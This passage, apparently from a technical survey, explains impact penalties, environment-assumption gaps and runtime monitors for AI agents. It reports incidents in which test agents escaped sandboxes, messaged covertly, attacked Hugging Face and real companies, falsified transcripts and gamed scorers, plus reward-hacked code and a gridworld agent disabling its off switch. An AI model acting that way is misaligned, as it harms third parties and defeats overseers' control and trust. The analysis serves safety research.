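A small gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves, illustrates the formula. The board has two rows of three squares. The agent starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The agent can reach the goal in two moves by walking through the vase and breaking it, or in four by going around along the bottom row. The agent can be in five squares while the vase is intact and in six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. Before the vase breaks, the agent can reach all 11. Afterwards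 it can reach only the 6 with the vase broken, so breaking the vase has a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45.

If the agent loses 1 point per move, the direct route saves 2 points. A penalty applied once, when the vase breaks, outweighs this saving if $\beta$ is above 4.4. The agent then goes around the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect from now on if it first took action $a$, with later rewards counting for less. The agent receives

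$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve under other goals gets a large penalty. Turner and colleagues argue that an action which preserves the ability to pursue many goals will probably also preserve the ability to pursue the right one, even if the designers have not written it down.

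### Three baselines and how each one fails

The starting state is the most obvious baseline. It works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it rewards the agent for interfering with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

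The database comparisons by Khurdi and by Kaya and colleagues also used the state before each run as their baseline. This is reasonable in a test where nobody else edits the data. In a live system, the same comparison would count every change made by other users as the agent's. If the agent were trained to keep that count low, it would have a reason to undo their work.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using it removes the reason to take the sushi, but it can cause offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The penalty caused this damage,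 as it did in the sushi test. The agent scored 0 with discounted relative reachability and 0.98 with no penalty.

Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Both measures passed all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests with this baseline. The third test involved a box that the agent could push into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it.

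Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an off switch that will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so waiting looks almost as good for its future as disabling the switch at once. With one auxiliary goal that rewards staying on and their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. To correct this, they simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results.

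A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so increases what the agent can achieve. AUP therefore penalises gains as well as losses, though Krakovna and colleagues point out that this may also get in the way of desirable changes.

The full version of AUP with simulated inaction achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. A version that compared only single steps disabled the off switch.

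Doing nothing can be dangerous, which makes it a poor baseline in some cases. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through moving a customer database. If stopping would leave the shop unable to take orders, a step that loses a day's orders may look no worse than the baseline. A better baseline would be finishing the move by the standard procedure, but someone has to define that for each task.

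### Changes that the representation leaves out

Suppose the state in the vase example records only the agent's position. The agent can reach all six states both before and after breaking the vase, so the penalty is 0 and the agent takes the direct route whatever the value of $\beta$. The measure therefore still requires a list of the things that can change, even though it doesn't require a list of harms.

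A complete list isn't enough either. Suppose the state records whether each of the 200 files in the folder exists, including the three that payroll needs, and the agent can delete any file but restore none. At first it can reach all $2^{200}$ combinations of present and missing files. The first deletion halves that number, so its deviation is 0.5. The second halves the remainder, for a deviation of 0.25, and the twentieth has a deviation of about one in a million. The penalty therefore depends on the order of the deletions and not on which files are deleted. The agent receives almost no penalty for deleting a payroll file last, but half the maximum penalty for deleting a useless temporary file first.

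Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. This could fix the example, but only if the feedback covers payroll. Their exact method also computes reachability between all pairs of states and needs a simulator for the baseline. They say this is not tractable beyond gridworlds.

AUP doesn't need an exhaustive list of states, but its auxiliary goals have to respond to the change in question. In the experiments, each goal assigned a random number to every state of the gridworld, and as few as five goals were enough to avoid the side effect in one test. That result is surprising, but those goals covered everything the gridworld contained. For the file agent, random scores over the variables $p$, $r$ and $b$ would give the same penalty for deleting a payroll file as for deleting any other file. An auxiliary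 goal such as "payroll runs on the 28th" would distinguish them, but to write it, the designer would already have to know about payroll.

The measures also protect the wrong party in some cases. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own future options. Suppose an agent moves a colleague's file to an archive that only the agent can open. The agent can still reach every state it could reach before, but the colleague can no longer read the file.

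### Impact measures for LLM agents

Researchers seem to rarely apply these measures directly to LLM agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives as one reason that the measures require observable states, but advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid computing reachable states or attainable rewards. Several overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple rules, each give a score $q_i(s,a)$ to every proposed action. The penalty has the same form as in AUP:

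$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|$$

Here $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The system picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the main agent's score. It raises $\lambda$ after each observed violation and lowers it slightly after each step without one. With a target rate of 5%, one violation raises $\lambda$ 19 times as much as one step without a violation lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations stays at or below the target, even if the sequence of situations is adversarial. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the observed rates were close to the targets.

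This improves on a fixed $\lambda$, which nobody knows how to choose. But the method can penalise only what the overseers notice. If every overseer gives a payroll deletion the same score as the baseline, $\Delta$ is 0 and no value of $\lambda$ will prevent the deletion. If the violation signal also misses the lost file, $\lambda$ goes down after the deletion and the measured violation rate stays on target. The proof also assumes that the baseline action becomes safe after enough caution. That assumption fails when the disk is about to fill up and waiting does damage.

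*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) states that researchers have studied the side effects of LLM agents mostly in evaluation, not in training. It cites tests in which agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the system had delivered the request twice. Suppose the write is a $100 payment to a supplier and the first attempt is still pending. Doing nothing would leave the supplier correctly paid, so a second payment is a side effect. But if the agent believes the first attempt failed, its baseline for doing nothing is that the supplier gets no money, and paying again looks like the intended effect of the task. A stepwise inaction penalty can detect the side effect only if its model of doing nothing includes the pending payment.

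## False assumptions about the environment, and agents that act on them

A pending payment can go through while an agent waits, because the payment service runs whether or not the agent calls it. Tests of agents often leave such changes out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is fine to carry out. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, that should make the agent stop. Every tool returns the same output for the same state and input, so Liu and colleagues can attribute any variation between runs to the agent, but only if nothing except the agent's calls changes the state.

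In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents often cancel first and then find that no suitable seat exists. A careful agent checks for a seat before it cancels, and in the simulation the seat is still there afterwards. On a live booking system, another customer may take the seat between the check and the cancellation, so the careful agent can strand the passenger too. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. This score measures how well agents notice reasons to stop, but not how they cope when someone else changes the situation.

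### The condition attached to a guarantee

A guarantee about an agent is conditional. If the environment satisfies some assumption $A$, the agent enters the unsafe set with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $A$ is false, the guarantee allows anything, so the overall limit is

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \Pr(A \text{ is false})$$

If a certificate puts the risk $\varepsilon$ at zero, but there is a 2% chance that its assumptions $A$ are wrong, the upper limit on the overall risk is 2%. Logs from the test environment can reduce $\varepsilon$, but they don't reduce the chance that $A$ is wrong if the test environment satisfied $A$ and the real one may not. That chance also doesn't average out over many runs, because a firm that runs its agent 1,000 times in a misconfigured environment exposes all 1,000 runs to the same mistake.

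In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define the model gap as the difference between the modelled environment and the real one, and the requirement gap as the difference between the written requirements and what the people concerned want. They argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world.

One of their examples of a model gap is a test that replaces an online service with a stand-in that lacks the service's rate limits. The file agent could run into this problem if it copies every file to secure storage before deleting it. Suppose the real storage service accepts 100 copies an hour and queues the rest, while the stand-in stores everything at once. The agent passes every test, but on a busy day it deletes a file whose copy is still in the queue. If the queue then fails, the file is lost.

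Assumptions about the environment can also become false after testing. In another of their examples, a program runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. The original test result was correct, but it applied to the environment before the update.

Two further assumptions are that the agent affects the world only through the tools as modelled, and that a test system is not connected to anything outside it. Both turned out to be false in the summer of 2026.

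### A package service that connected isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. It had also switched off safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do without them.

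The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had already begun leaving notes for one another there in May, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. The agents were therefore never isolated from each other. A model of the environment that listed "installs a package" as the service's only effect omitted that the service also stored text other agents could read.

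Isolation from the internet failed because the service could go online to fetch packages, and agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because their data lacked a small part of the activity.

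The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

A monitor that computed the predicate "internet access is disabled" from the sandbox's settings would have marked it true throughout the attack, because those settings show what OpenAI configured, not what the agent could reach.

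Some of the agents' records were also wrong. METR found that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misreported at least one command, always on a small scale. Any abstraction map that reads transcripts, including Baheri and Wei's, depends on the transcripts recording what actually ran.

The agents were also wrong about their environment. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret text called a flag. Most agents already had the right flag through cheating, but they believed that the scoring program also checked how they had obtained it. (Here, an agent "believes" something if its written reasoning asserts it and its actions fit.) According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the attack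 did not raise their scores.

### A simulation with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. The prompt told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments had left the connection open.

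In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them in more detail. They found no other case of similar or greater severity. The details of the January incident below come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

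| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to a third party's machine; the model saw one person's personal information | Took the machine for part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data | Recognised the system as real and continued |
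| Mythos 5 | A malicious software package ran on 15 real systems; the model used one company's credentials to go further into its systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Break-in at one company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Recognised the system as real and stopped |

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of the risk from an open connection, because the total presumably includes many runs in environments that really were closed. The six runs also aren't independent, since four of them used the same scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The false assumption lasted for months. The connection was open in at least one test in January, and Anthropic discovered the problem in July. The two affected organisations that it had reached by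 the time of its first report had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the false belief its prompt had created, and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its September assessment, Anthropic placed more of the responsibility on the models. It described "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

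The runs support this revision. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, but it did not stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

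OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the models without their usual safeguards because they assumed the tests were isolated, so those safeguards couldn't limit the damage when isolation failed. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Anthropic's prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real targets as harmless ones.

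### Why search makes an omission more dangerous

Krentsel and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated each one when a test read it. It would not have been able to return a real user's data.

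The case involves both a requirement gap and a model gap. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values it receives, and the benchmark's predictable values did not represent real ones. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but the written requirements would still have allowed a program that loses everything in a crash.

A programmer would be unlikely to write such a program by accident. Suppose one draft in 1,000 uses the trick, every such draft is faster than every honest one, and all drafts pass the tests. If an agent submits its first draft, the chance that it uses the trick is 0.1%. If the agent writes $N$ independent drafts and submits the fastest, the chance is

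$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

which is 63% for 1,000 drafts and 99.3% for 5,000. The tests and the flaw in them are the same throughout. More search turns a rare accident into the expected result.

This happens only if the flaw improves the score. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that the tests miss and that has no effect on speed. The fastest draft then has a 0.1% chance of containing it, however many drafts the agent writes. Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking by whether the flaw improves the score. Their example is a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations happen to overlap. A race condition that just escapes the tests is an ordinary missed bug. It is reward hacking if the agent removes the locks that prevent the error because the program runs faster without them, and the tests omit the workload that would reveal it.

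The 27% chance that the 200-file agent harms payroll likewise assumes that it picks files at random. Suppose instead that it is scored on how much disk space it frees, so it deletes the 20 largest files. If the three payroll files are the largest in the folder, it destroys all three every time without intending any harm, whereas it never touches them if they are the smallest. A failure rate measured on one agent is therefore weak evidence of how often another will fail if it optimises harder or for something else.

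OpenAI's incident fits this pattern. 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. METR adds that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. If a task can't be solved as intended, an agent can pass it only by using something the designers overlooked.

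On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew of, and on 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another way to reach the internet.

The link to selection during training is less certain. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded it. The company says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in the tests, but it did not compare the model with one trained without such rewards.

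### What a 94% blocking rate measured

The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a transaction study in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but safe and correct completion mostly stayed under 5%. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the original study, reports that the agents rarely completed tasks safely even without a filter, and that many of their violations consisted of making up information. This suggests a simpler explanation for the low completion rate than agents again searching for a way around a barrier.

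Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. In the filtered version, the same LLM also acted as a verifier. It compared each proposed action with the written policy and could reject it, and the agent could then revise it. "Safe success" means the agent left the database in the correct final state without breaking the policy.

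| Model and setting | Success, no filter | Safe success, no filter | Success, filter | Safe success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| 20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| 9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe success were close to zero without the filter and stayed the same or rose slightly with it, so the filter didn't cause the low rates. Its clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

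The 94% figure applies only to the larger model in the retail setting, where the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. That model used invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of its retail episodes. In one of them, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. A real shop's system would probably have found nobody or opened a stranger's account.

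A lookup with an invented name can look normal to the verifier, because nothing in the call shows where the name came from. Sah and colleagues report outcomes for only three safety rejections for this model in the retail setting, and none led to a successful task. The 94.1% therefore probably consists mostly of other objections, so it is weak evidence that the filter stopped invented identities.

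Sah and colleagues also argue that agents recover poorly after a block, but most of the low success rate after a block reflects how rarely these agents succeeded at all. Across all episodes with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a rejection and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. In episodes with both a rejection and a tool error, the success rate was 7.7%.

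They propose a check that rejects any identifier that has not already appeared in the session. A program could apply this check without judging anyone's intentions, and the check would have stopped the John Doe lookup. They have not tested it yet, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Before each run, a program inside the sandbox can check for a connection left open by misconfiguration by trying to reach an outside address, and cancel the run if it succeeds. This test would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's environments. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents got out through a flaw in a service they had permission to use. Guarding against such flaws calls for fewer shared services and for barriers that don't all fail together. OpenAI's technical report adds that establishing a security guarantee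 once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

Accurate information may help when an agent acts on a false belief. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But Opus 4.7 carried on even after it had recognised that its target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Models therefore also need training to stop when they find evidence that a target is real.

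Some false beliefs come from the agent itself. Krentsel and colleagues note that coding agents often request software packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. An agent that checks only whether a package exists may then install the attacker's version. Checking the name against a list of approved packages is safer.

An agent that exploits a gap may understand its environment, and correcting its beliefs can make cheating easier. If OpenAI's agents had known that the scorer accepted any correct flag, they could have submitted the flags they already had. Hugging Face might then not have been attacked, but the test would have counted cheating as success. A fix must change what earns a good score, for example by testing a key-value store with random values.

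Giving agents an acceptable way to stop also helps. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 had no acceptable way to stop. According to SC Media, it accidentally broke its intended target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to end the exercise. The environment prevented this, so it looked for another target.

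## Checking the model against the world while the agent runs

A connection test at the start of a run cannot show that a sandbox will stay isolated, so a guarantee that assumes isolation may lapse without anyone knowing. A program can instead compare each step of the run with the model, and the guarantee holds for as long as the two agree.

Engineers developed this idea for cars, trains and robots. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014; extended version, 2016) starts from a model of a machine and its surroundings, together with a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state. A theorem prover then derives a monitor, a formula that a computer can evaluate on each new set of sensor readings. If the formula is true, the step from the previous readings to the current ones is consistent with the model.

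### A monitor for a water tank

Their running example is a tank that holds at most $m$ litres. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller measures the level $x$ and chooses a flow $f$, which is negative when water drains out. The model allows any flow with

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

After $t$ seconds the level is $x + ft$. Since $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the tank gains at most $m - x$ litres before the controller chooses again, so it never overflows. The monitor for this model, with a plus sign marking the new values, is

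$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\ \wedge\ x^+ = x + f^+t^+\ \wedge\ x \ge 0\ \wedge\ x^+ \ge 0\ \wedge\ 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

It checks the controller's choice, the change in the water level, and whether the controller ran on time.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is then 0.5 litres a second. If faulty software chooses 0.8, which would raise the level to 10.6, it fails a check before the valve moves, and a fallback such as closing the valve replaces the command. If the software chooses 0.4, the model predicts a level of 9.8. A reading of 9.9 would still be below the limit, but it wouldn't match the model, so the proof would no longer cover this run and the fallback would take over.

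Mitsch and Platzer reject a simpler monitor that checks only that the level is at most 10, because the tank has already overflowed by the time the check fails.

The prover derives the formula from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. This statement is hard to evaluate quickly because the model contains a loop and a differential equation. The prover replaces the loop with a single pass and the equation with its solution. The conditions that it cannot prove in advance form the monitor. Each replacement is a step in a proof, so the original statement is true whenever the monitor is true.

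*ModelPlex* resembles Simplex, an older design that also switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs because its monitors are proved correct and check the whole model, including the surroundings. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on robot hardware.

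### What the proof still assumes

By the main theorem, the real system is safe at each measurement if it starts in a permitted state and the monitor is true for every pair of consecutive measurements. Each observed step is then a possible step of the model, so by induction the whole observed sequence is a possible run, and the safety proof covers all such runs.

This is less demanding than the transition condition because the model only has to contain the steps that occur in the current run, and the monitor checks each one. If the model omits a real step, the monitor raises an alarm when that step happens.

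Because the alarm may come too late, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which assumes a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model before the next measurement. If the true flow may exceed the chosen flow $f$ by up to 0.2 litres a second, the level could reach $9 + 2(f + 0.2)$, so the monitor permits a flow of at most 0.3. But if a broken valve lets in 0.5 litres a second more than the controller chose, a flow of 0.3 brings the level to 10.6 before the next measurement. They say that no method can guarantee safety without such a limit. Monitoring can then only detect the deviation at the next measurement and start the fallback to reduce the damage.

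The sensors must also be as accurate as the model assumes. With a tolerance of 0.2 litres, a reading of 9 could mean a true level of 9.2, so the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.4 litres per second. If the sensor reads 0.5 litres too low, then after two seconds the reading has risen from 9 to 9.8, as predicted, while the true level has risen from 9.5 to 10.3. The monitor doesn't detect the error because it is the same in both readings.

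The fallback has to act in time. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback can always replace a wrong command, because the system can discard the command before it takes effect. But a deviation in the surroundings can be detected only through its effects. The recovery theorem for that case applies to a fallback that takes over where the deviation begins, but they note that in a physical system "there is no way of reverting time".

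The monitor also covers only the harm that the safety condition describes. According to a corollary in the 2016 article, the monitor remains correct if irrelevant quantities change, such as the temperature of the water. Otherwise, a warm day could invalidate the guarantee. But if scalding water flows into a tank that people use for washing their hands, every reading can fit the model while somebody gets burned, so the designer is still responsible for the labelling condition.

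### Reading back the effect of a tool call

For a software agent, the equivalent of a sensor reading is a query that shows what a tool call did. Let $F$ be the set of files in the shared folder before the agent deletes file $g$, and $F^+$ the set afterwards. The model predicts

$$F^+ = F \setminus \{g\}$$

A program can list the folder after each call and halt the agent if this is false. The system by He and colleagues also aborts when a result breaks the tool's contract, but a tool may report success without having done anything. Listing the folder avoids relying on that report. Judges that inspect the environment after a run may find the same discrepancy, but only after the agent has made all its other calls.

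| What happens to the agent with 40 files | Does the comparison reveal it? | Loss before the agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports success, but a lock kept the file in place | Yes | None |
| The path `shared/../payroll` leads outside the folder | Yes, because no file in the folder is missing | The payroll file |
| The tool treats an asterisk in a file name as a wildcard and deletes everything | Yes | 39 files too many |
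| Opening a spreadsheet runs a macro that writes to another folder | Only if the program also reads that folder | Whatever the macro overwrote |
| The agent deletes the only copy of a signed contract | No, because the folder changes as predicted | The contract |
| The agent deletes a file that payroll needs on another server | No, for the same reason | The payroll file |

Halting mainly prevents repeated harm. If a faulty tool deletes one extra file with every call, a job with 20 deletions loses 20 extra files without the check and one with it. But if the first call empties the folder, the agent halts only after all the files are gone.

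The designer could make deletions reversible at first by having the tool move each file to a quarantine folder and a separate program delete it after 35 days. This works even when nobody has recorded what depends on a file. If payroll needs one of the files, the payroll run on the 28th fails while the file still exists, and someone can restore it, though employees may be paid late. An email or a bank transfer usually has no such quarantine, so the check must come before the tool call.

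Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested checks of this kind on shell commands, which are text instructions to an operating system. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Every false alarm came from checking the commands' options against incomplete help texts. For file edits, a program that rejects uncertain edits silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials. These are good results for malformed actions, but a valid command can still cause harm, for example by deleting a payroll file.

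Another precaution is to withhold certification where the model has little data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe, but forklifts use that shortcut. Delgrange proposes updating the estimated error of the abstraction as data arrive, so that the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified before the robot takes it. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. A simple version for the file agent would require a person's approval for the first deletion in any folder the agent has not handled before.

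### When other people change the folder

A monitor that halts the agent on every unpredicted change works badly in a shared folder. If colleagues change the folder's list of files at random times, six times an hour on average, the chance that no such change occurs during a half-hour job is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, so the monitor would halt the agent in about 95% of jobs.

Mitsch and Platzer handle the similar problem in the tank by including expected disturbances in the model, so that only larger ones trigger the fallback. A designer can likewise allow changes that the server's log attributes to a colleague. The safety proof then has to hold even when colleagues make such changes, which may require a fresh check immediately before each deletion. The monitor can also attribute the agent's effects to a colleague, for example when the agent's edit triggers a macro that later runs under the colleague's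 account.

### What read-back gained in tests

Retries are a common source of unintended effects because an error message doesn't always mean that the action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated tools whose replies may get lost, whose changes may appear late, and which may complete only part of a request. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the tool had received the request.

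One agent retried after an error without checking. The other used a wrapper that read the system's state and retried only if the intended change was absent. The wrapper also attached an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Both agents used the same small Gemini model, with 25 runs in each setting.

| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
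|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The reduction in duplicates is large and consistent. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call it significant in all six settings, but by their own figures it meets the usual 5% threshold in four and narrowly misses it in the other two. The baseline is also weak, because the agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys.

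In a separate test on the customer task, plain retry succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking first and retrying if necessary in about 72%, and checking without ever retrying in about 80%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. A retry can do damage if the check reads an old copy of the data and misses a completed action.

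The customer task required exactly one welcome message, yet at the high fault level the wrapper scored 100% success while 20% of its runs contained duplicates. The paper's success formula for this task may explain the discrepancy, because it covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages. A read-back check based on that formula would confirm the activation but miss a second welcome message. Someone has to write such a condition for every tool, and any effect the condition omits goes unchecked.

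Read-back can also correct what agents say about their work. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the final state reduced the rate of incorrect claims about the outcome by about 28 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs. When an action had only partly succeeded, the reduction was about 52 points, though this was measured over just 27 pairs. Agents based on a GPT model did not improve, because they already reported cautiously.

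### Contracts between layers

Systems often combine several checks. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three, because the information they need becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that must visit three residents and bring water if needed. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules before the robot moves. An operational layer checks the current situation and blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the movement itself, for instance by limiting the arm's force.

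Each layer has its own probabilistic contract, also called an assume-guarantee contract. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. Let $p_U$ be the probability that the user layer keeps its promise, $p_{O|U}$ the probability that the operational layer does so given that the user layer has, and $p_{F|OU}$ the probability that the functional layer does so given that both others have. Then

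$$\Pr(\text{all three hold}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}$$

With their illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 85.7%. If only the separate success rates are known, say 95%, 90% and 92%, we can calculate only a lower limit. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so all three layers hold at least 77% of the time. If the operational layer drops from 90% to 75%, this lower limit falls to 62%, and improving both other layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

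The operational layer is an assumption monitor, which checks during the run whether the conditions behind the other guarantees still hold. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which LLMs without a dedicated monitor failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 70.72% when the requests were adversarially disguised. For their 90% figure, they assume a purpose-built checker and no attacker. Recognising an unsuitable request is also a different task from recognising an unsuitable environment, so the 90% is little more than a placeholder.

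### When layers share a false assumption

Separate success rates don't determine how often the layers fail together. The table uses the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% throughout.

| Overlap between failures | All three layers hold | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 77.0% | 0% |
| Independent | 78.7% | 0.04% |
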